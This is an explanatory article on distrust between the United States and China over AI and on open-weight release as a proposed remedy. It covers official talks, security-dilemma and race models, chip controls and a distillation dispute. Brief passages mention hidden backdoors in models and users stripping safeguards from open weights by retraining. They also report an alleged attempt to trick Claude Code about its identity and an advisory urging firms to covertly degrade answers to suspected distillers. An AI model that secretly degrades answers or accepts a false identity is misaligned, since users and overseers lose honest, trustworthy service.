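# Distrust between AI powers and open-source collaboration as a proposed remedy

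## Trust, openness and the two leading AI powers

The United States and China have the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Each government fears that the other will use advanced AI to gain military or economic power over it, and each doubts the other's promises of restraint. Some governments, scholars and developers propose openness as a remedy. They argue that if companies and laboratories publish their models and research, rivals can inspect each other's work, build on it together and worry less about what is hidden. Opponents answer that publishing gives an adversary useful tools, or that it is just another way of competing. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "trust" and "openness", since each word has several meanings.

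### Trust between states

Xiao Qian, who is second in charge at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, gives a working definition of trust in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025). One state trusts another when it has positive expectations about the other's intentions, commitments and actions. A state can have one of these expectations without the others. For example, a government may believe that its rival sincerely wants to avoid an AI accident and still doubt that the rival would report one. Xiao summarizes trust as credibility, predictability and reliability, which a state can find even in a competitor it dislikes.

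A trust deficit exists when each side expects the other to break commitments, hide capabilities or exploit restraint. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) applies the term to the United States and China in AI, and attributes the deficit to institutions and structure more than to feeling. Both governments recognise some of the same dangers, such as loss of control over military systems or the misuse of models that generate text and images. But they seldom act on these dangers together, because each first asks whether a joint step would help the other side more. AI makes the problem worse because the systems are complex and change fast, so outsiders have trouble verifying their purpose or risks.

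Xiao adds that the two countries tend to understand trust differently. In Western security policy, rules, mechanisms and transparency are supposed to build trust gradually. Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation, and holds that when distrust is deep, the risks of formal cooperation in a sensitive field may outweigh the benefits. This is one scholar's generalisation, and officials on either side will not always fit it. But if it is roughly right, an American negotiator could offer disclosure as a first step towards trust while a Chinese counterpart considers the step premature. Xiao advises the two countries to stop aiming for "strategic mutual trust", which is unrealistic for now, and instead to reduce the risk of miscalculation through narrower work, such as exchanging information about AI failures.

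It also matters whether a state distrusts the other government, a company or a product. According to Xiao, Washington increasingly sees Chinese AI as a strategic challenge, while Beijing believes American talk of security hides an attempt to contain China. A state may distrust a company because it could pass technology or data to its government, whatever its staff intend. The United States has put Chinese companies and institutions on an export control list partly because of such concerns. A state may also distrust a product. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

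Evidence that a product is trustworthy does not necessarily show that its maker or its maker's government is. Suppose an engineer downloads a foreign model, tests it for months and finds no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger. The tests give the engineer reason to trust that model, less reason to trust the company's next one, and almost no information about what the country's armed forces are building.

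### Why these two countries

Other states have strong AI researchers and companies, but an understanding that excluded either the United States or China would miss much of the work on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. As of late 2026, American companies have the strongest models. Chinese companies are behind them but lead in publishing models that anyone can download.

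Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. The gap looks wider in the specialised chips that AI requires. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced American chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the US designer Nvidia. Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China develops its own, which Bessent thought were "probably many years behind". He was defending American policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

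Both countries are also gathering partners. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in the field, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

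### Grades of openness

A language model's developer can publish some of its components and keep others private. These components include the code that defines and trains the model, the mostly textual training data, and the parameters, or weights. The weights are billions of numbers that the computer adjusts during training until the model predicts the data well. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has a copy of them and the code to run them has a working model.

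| What the developer offers | Example | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | The 2024 paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described GRPO, a training method | The idea, and the results that the developer chose to report | Rebuild the method with one's own code, data and computers |
| Open code | vLLM, a program for running language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley | Every line of the program | Run it, change it and look for flaws, but only with a model from elsewhere |
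| Open weights | The Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company | The model's design and all its parameters, but usually not its training data | Run the model privately, test it without limit, study its inner workings and train it further |
| Open weights with training data | The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle | The parameters, the data and the training code | Search the data for the origin of a behaviour, or repeat the training with enough computing power |
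| Access only through a company's servers | The Claude models of Anthropic, a San Francisco company | The model's answers, and whatever documents the company publishes | Send it requests, on the company's terms |

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule marks them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Other developers could add the method to their own training software from DeepSeek's paper, without using any of the company's models.

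The largest practical step in openness is from server access to open weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can record requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user or replace the model overnight. Outsiders have to take the company's word that the model they test is the one others will use later. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can examine a fixed copy for as long as they like, but the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or recall them. Users can also remove safeguards through further training.

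A model's weights are much harder to understand than a program's code, though. A programmer can follow code line by line, but the weights are an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can work out what some of them do, but this falls well short of fully explaining the model. Access to the training data helps because investigators can search it for the source of a behaviour.

The term "open-source AI" needs care. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the release of all the data, which privacy or copyright law may forbid. Most models that journalists and politicians call open-source fall short of even this standard and are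 open-weight models.

Some companies in both the United States and China release certain models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps its leading models on its own servers but published the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. The Chinese company Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept those of its top "Max" models private.

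### Official talks on AI since 2024

The American and Chinese governments have tried to reduce their distrust through talks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides described the meeting positively afterwards, but according to Xiao they had come with different agendas. The Chinese delegation emphasised the development of AI, protested against American trade restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead global governance. The Americans wanted to discuss whether AI systems were safe and reliable, and raised what they regarded as Chinese misuse of the technology.

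In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The promise was specific, but it gave neither side a way to check the other's systems. When Xiao wrote in April 2025, nearly a year after the Geneva talks, the governments had not scheduled a second round.

Top-level contact resumed under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. It was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for bilateral dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more guarded, writing of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. The White House adopted, in substance, the Chinese phrase "constructive strategic stability"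 to describe the relationship, but the two governments' accounts of the meeting differed in places. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House reported shared positions on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm.

News of a planned official AI dialogue followed in July. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in discussing shared risks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The first session nevertheless took place in September, during the two countries' regular trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first AI dialogue within those consultations, but the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier.

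Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two almost identical official texts side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence" instead of the Chinese text's "AI", and schedules the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general; specialists normally reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House maintained both sides had agreed to use the term.

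The wording matters less than what the announcement left open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is therefore too early to compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as some commentators did. Three days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry said that it was willing to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva.

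Bessent set out the American expectations in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

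Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement is much broader in subject than the nuclear promise of 2024. Xi's statement in the Chinese account was more general and did not mention armed forces. He said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), published in Russian by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had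 explained how the understanding would work.

By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating, though governments can run such a channel without publicizing it. There were also no reports of a separate November session of the dialogue, which the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have replaced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

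## Why competition over AI erodes trust

Two governments can lose trust in each other even if neither wants a conflict. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each must protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. The same navy could raid the coast or cut off the trade of any other maritime state, so Japan had reason to worry whatever British ministers intended. This is called the security dilemma. One state's precaution threatens another and provokes a response, which seems to confirm that the precaution was necessary.

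Distrust can grow even when neither side is wrong about the facts. Before the First World War, the British regarded Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that it was, but thought the British tended to overlook what the Germans knew, that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could hold Germany's colonies and trade hostage.

According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

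### What AI adds to the dilemma

Jervis expected the security dilemma to ease when states can defend themselves more easily than they can attack, and when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. A model that helps a company find and repair flaws in its software can also help an army find flaws in an enemy's. A government that sees its rival train a larger model therefore learns little about what the model is for.

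This overlap also makes an agreement hard to verify. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on earlier work by political scientists. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal secrets that leave it vulnerable. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this trade-off is worst for technologies that look alike in military and civilian form and are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed.

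They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence in the specialists' sense. Such a system would probably need enormous data centres that satellites can see, separate from most civilian work. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

A government that can see a rival's data centre still learns little about what the model inside can do. Developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it after training, and they may keep it private for months. Foreign governments therefore have to estimate those abilities, and cautious ones will tend to err on the high side.

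The other difficulty is that a lead in AI may last only months, because methods spread quickly and competitors train similar models. Some American advocates of a race believe that even a short lead could bring lasting dominance, because the first state to build superintelligence could use it to disable its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman assume this to test the case for racing. They point out that it requires an abrupt leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Nobody knows which kind of progress to expect, but a government that believes in the leap would risk falling permanently behind if it waited to find out.

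### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether an AI race is inevitable depends partly on what the competitors want. Suppose each can either race to build the most powerful and dangerous systems or hold back. If their preferences form a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Each also has little reason to trust the other's promise of restraint, because the other would gain by breaking it.

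In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side can do better by changing course alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Jervis illustrates this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves to chase a rabbit. Voicing that doubt makes things worse, since it gives the others more reason to leave first.

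A planner can also miss the cooperative outcome by not considering it. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, and recommended building. He did not mention that neither might build one.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner would be in great danger. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of the system if progress were fast enough to give a decisive advantage. Whoever did control it would have as great an advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.

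Fear can produce a race that nobody wants. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival will build, since 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it believed the chance of China building one was below 10%.

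The following example illustrates how much trust is enough. The numbers represent how well one state thinks it would do in each of the four possible outcomes. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured a government's preferences this way.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 60% will race, although it would prefer that nobody did, and its rival will then have new evidence that this government will not hold back.

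Open publication could raise or lower this threshold. If a state that holds back can use the models and methods a racing rival publishes, it falls less far behind, and the 0 might rise to 1. But a racing state can also use what a restrained rival publishes, and the 3 might rise to 3.5.

| Effect of openness | Restraint against a racer | Racing against a restrained rival | Lowest probability at which restraint pays |
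|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Helps a restrained state keep up | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Helps a racing state get further ahead | 0 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 3.5 | 2/3 |

With these numbers, the two effects cancel out. People arguing for or against openness often mention only one of them. Openness may also change *p*, if what a state publishes helps a rival predict what that state will do.

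In their illustration, Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint while the rival races. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival also shows restraint is above 1/9, or about 11%. This fits their view that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. The threshold is low because they believe a race would be almost as disastrous as losing one. A leader who thought the country could survive a race but not a defeat might replace the 0 with −10, which would raise the threshold to 11/19, or about 58%.

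The argument also assumes that governments care above all about security, but some leaders may want to win for the sake of wealth, prestige or power over others. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 in the worked example instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint would be the worse choice however confident a government was in its rival. Jervis notes that even then, players have reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again indefinitely, because they can punish cheating later. A decisive lead would remove that incentive, since the loser might never have a chance to punish the winner.

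Each country can find statements by the other that suggest it would prefer to win. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026 Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Such statements make it easier to believe that either government would race against a rival that had verifiably stopped, though they do not prove it.

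Katzke and Futerman would answer that a leader who prefers to win has underestimated the dangers of winning. This argument is fairly convincing for war and loss of control, which threaten everyone, and less convincing for the concentration of power, which endangers a country's democracy but might appeal to whoever would hold it.

### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Formal models of technology races give reason to doubt what advocates of openness often assume, that governments would worry less if they knew more about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is deducted from that capability. The team with the highest remaining capability wins, and its safety level is the probability that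 its AI causes no disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which at its maximum means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

*Racing to the precipice* presents as surprising its finding that information increases the risks of an AI race. In one example, two teams have maximum enmity, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, each settles on a safety level of 1/2, because more caution would reduce its chance of winning too much. The risk of disaster is then 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by abandoning safety. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk rises to about 67%. Knowledge reduces the risk when the lead is wide, to 10% for a lead of 0.9, but narrow leads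 are more common, and a lead of 0.05 raises the risk to 95%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more mixed result. In their model, competitors who learn each other's capabilities compete less hard and can be more careful if they are unequally matched, but compete harder if they are close. The most important difference from the earlier model is how much a lead affects who wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which makes a known near-tie as dangerous as possible. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lead only improves the chance of winning, by an amount that they vary, so the runner-up has less to gain from cutting safety to get ahead.

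Real competitors may not relax when they find that they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe ways to proceed. Participants were more willing to take risks when they were behind. Their general risk aversion did not significantly predict their choices once the analysis included their position and what had happened earlier in the game. They chose the unsafe option less often when it exposed them personally to a high risk. Volunteers in a game are a poor substitute for governments, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a clear American lead would make China more careful.

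These models deal with knowledge of how capable a rival is, not of the precautions it takes. Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety levels simultaneously, so none can show the others that it is being careful and ask for the same in return. Evidence of a rival's precautions could raise *p* in the trust dilemma, whereas a published test score may only show each side that the race is close.

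### Chip controls and countermeasures

The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, arguing that the Chinese military could use them. China responded by requiring licences, from August 2023, for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, a day after another round of American chip controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, metals essential to many electronic products. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the two governments suspended these last two measures for a year.

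The American chip controls and the Chinese mineral controls can both be explained as defensive. American officials did not want to equip a rival army, and Chinese officials wanted to discourage further restrictions. But the controls also gave each country evidence that the other would use its position in the supply chain to hold back a competitor's industry.

China came to distrust even the American chips it could legally buy. In May 2025 US lawmakers proposed requiring advanced chips for export to be able to confirm their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. On 31 July China's internet regulator, citing the American calls for location tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or remote off switch. The worry was still reasonable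 from a Chinese point of view, because if Congress could require a tracking function, it might later require other functions. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given China another reason for distrust earlier in July, when he said on television that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology.

Chinese companies could also use the best American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It covers any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. It also adds licence requirements for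 advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

The Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a fix to existing policy, saying that companies should not be able to circumvent export restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It had grounds for concern, since ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

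China's foreign ministry saw the rule differently, accusing Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the rule a departure from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The timing made the commerce ministry's complaint easier to believe, because the department announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he would meet Xi.

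American officials understood that China might react badly to such measures. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late. A government that delays a precaution to preserve good relations runs some risk of being exploited, and in Washington taking that risk had begun to draw public criticism.

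China's threats deserve to be taken seriously because it has carried out similar ones. In August 2026, after the United States restricted goods ranging from cotton to drones and robots, China tightened controls on drone technology exports to the United States and penalised seven American organisations. It also opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

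Misunderstanding explains only part of this history. The United States openly wants to keep its lead in AI, so Chinese officials have good reason to say that the controls are meant to slow China down. American officials are probably right that some companies have evaded the controls. Better information would do little to remove distrust that is based on an accurate understanding of the other side's aims.

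### The distillation dispute

Chip controls also made distillation more attractive to developers short of computing power. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one, which is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the controls, since Chinese developers can build on the work of American rivals even though they cannot buy the same hardware.

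On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how these companies used it. According to the advisory, the companies collected billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, in millions of exchanges with American models. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around the American companies' regional restrictions.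 MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies judged that this was happening "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The accusation is detailed, but some details need explaining. The advisory places DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of V3 in mind. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone build on it. Neither point shows that the main accusation is wrong, but both would give a reader in Beijing who already doubted it reasons to keep doubting.

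Two Chinese ministries rejected the claims the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but spent more of its statement defending distillation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, including on open Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The comparison with open Chinese models leaves out the main American complaint, which is that the American companies had forbidden the access in question, whereas anyone may download an open model.

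Washington saw the use of intermediaries as evidence that Chinese companies would break rules whenever they stood to gain, and because the Chinese government supposedly knew about it, the issue became a matter between states. Beijing took the advisory to show that the United States would call ordinary competition an attack once Chinese companies became good at it. The accusation came only two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington.

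The proposed defences may deepen the suspicion. The agencies advised American companies to detect unusual patterns of use, share intelligence about them and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A company that follows the last recommendation gives some customers worse answers without telling them. This may well work against distillation, but it gives foreign customers who read the advisory a new reason to distrust any American model that runs on its maker's servers.

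In October, Anthropic took a more transparent step and stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a method of extracting the model's reasoning (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The same newsletter reported that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese companies on its main export blacklist over distillation. Washington did order its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order.

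By late November Chinese AI companies faced both the chip rule and stronger American defences against distillation. Z.AI had missed a November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because those defences had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. If these accounts are right, they support both the American claim that distillation mattered to Chinese progress and the Chinese claim that American security measures hold back Chinese companies. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models around three times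 as large.

### Restrictions by country and owner

American developers began excluding Chinese users well before the advisory. In July 2024 OpenAI started blocking requests from China to its models, which it had never officially offered there. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, including China. It argued that governments could require such owners to share data or help intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad could distil its models or use them to support Chinese military projects.

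A company can enforce a rule about ownership more easily than one about intentions, which it cannot observe. The Commerce Department's chip rule relies on a similar test. But an ownership rule treats a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore the same way as a contractor of the Chinese armed forces, and the studio cannot prove itself harmless without changing owners. Chinese officials can then easily argue that American companies object to who their customers are. The physicist Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models, moved to Google DeepMind the same month, citing Anthropic's statements about China as one reason.

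The restrictions also created much of the business for the transfer stations. Some of their customers were presumably ordinary programmers who wanted a better tool, while others were collecting training data. Both groups look like people in China hiding their location. The American agencies then cited the use of these intermediaries as part of the evidence of malicious distillation and advised companies to watch their users more closely.

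China also restricts access. Companies that offer AI chatbots to the Chinese public have to register them with the authorities, and the best-known American chatbots are not available there. The Chinese government says its rules protect security and social stability, while American critics see them as censorship and protectionism. China has also drafted export controls on AI, which could limit what Chinese developers share with foreigners.

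## The case that open release builds trust

Chip licences, server accounts and promises of restraint all leave one country dependent on another's decisions. Supporters of open release want to reduce that dependence. A company that downloads a foreign model no longer has to trust the maker with its data or hope the service continues.

Supporters argue that open release improves relations between rivals through four mechanisms: inspection, secure access, shared stakes and contact between engineers. People often conflate these, although each can work or fail without the others.

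### Four mechanisms

Inspection is the most direct way for open release to build trust. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who tests it, and others can repeat any test whose results they doubt. A clean result should lower suspicion, but how much depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign model contains a backdoor. A clean result lowers that chance to about 11% if the tests would catch half of all backdoors, and to about 2% if they would catch 90%.

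For open release to build trust by letting a rival test the model, the tests must be good, which is hard to establish for something as opaque as a model's weights. The published model must also be the one that worries the rival, and officials must believe their own testers. James Landay, of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agrees that the word "open" suggests trustworthiness. But according to HAI, he argues that outsiders cannot properly test or challenge a developer's work until they have the training data too.

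Secure access means a rival cannot cut the user off. In 2026 the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to end foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the order unnerved American technology executives, who feared it would undercut Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad. The order would not have affected an Indonesian hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines.

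However, that hospital would need suitable chips and people to maintain the system. Most users do not want the trouble, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) concedes while defending open Chinese models. They can rent the model from a hosting company in their own country, which still keeps their data at home. Secure access also depends on the old copy remaining useful. Models go out of date quickly, and the developer can withhold newer versions even though it cannot recall those it has already released.

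Secure access makes trust less necessary rather than creating it, because a country that nobody can cut off does not have to rely on its supplier's good intentions. Secure access could still calm a rivalry. Jervis argued that a state reacts less sharply to ambiguous signs when it could survive a betrayal, and a state with its own copies of good models has less to fear from betrayal.

If both countries benefit from open models, both have something to lose by cutting ties. A growing number of American programmers and companies were choosing Chinese open models by the end of 2025, according to AFP's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025). Some of these users would presumably object to a complete break with China. The developer benefits too, because people who adapt a model and build tools around it provide what Zweifel-Keegan calls free research and development.

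To illustrate the possible effect, suppose that in the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a race begun by either side would destroy shared work worth 1 to each. Every outcome except mutual restraint becomes worse by 1, so a government should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 1/2, rather than 2/3. But the threshold falls only if racing destroys the shared work, and so far the two countries have competed hard while their programmers kept using each other's open models. If only one country relies on the other's tools, only that country gains a new reason for restraint.

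Access that cannot be withdrawn also weakens the two sides' shared stake in good relations, because a downloaded model keeps working after a dispute. The user would still lose new versions, corrections and other people's improvements, which matter most where the two sides are still working on something together.

Contact between engineers could build trust more gradually. People who maintain the same software report flaws to each other, review each other's code and argue about what to change. Huawei has been on the American export blacklist since 2019, but in 2023 it joined the foundation that oversees PyTorch, a programming library for AI that Meta created. Its engineers can work there with people from American chip companies.

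Open-weight models create less contact between engineers than open software does. A company usually trains a model privately and publishes the finished weights, which anyone can download without contacting the developers. Even if engineers come to trust each other, the officials who decide on export controls would have to share that trust, and they may consider the contact itself a security risk.

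### China's official position

The Chinese government has supported open-source AI in official statements since at least October 2023, when its foreign ministry called on the world to "make AI technologies available to the public under open source terms" (quoted in Xu and Castro, 2024, *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the policy in more detail in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the plan's 13 points, on an open ecosystem, proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for them, safety guidelines, and the sharing of technical documentation. The reasons given are mainly economic, namely lower barriers to innovation, less duplicated investment and wider access. China Daily likewise presented the communities as a way for developing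 countries to take part in AI innovation.

China's plan also calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive technology resources", without defining which resources are sensitive. American officials could describe their chip controls in much the same way, since they too claim to withhold only sensitive technology.

President Xi personally backed the policy when he opened the next World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Full text*, the official English version of the speech, Xi (2026) said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He placed this under economic development and mentioned trust only in a separate passage on safety, where he said that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" there, as well as placing one country's security above that of others.

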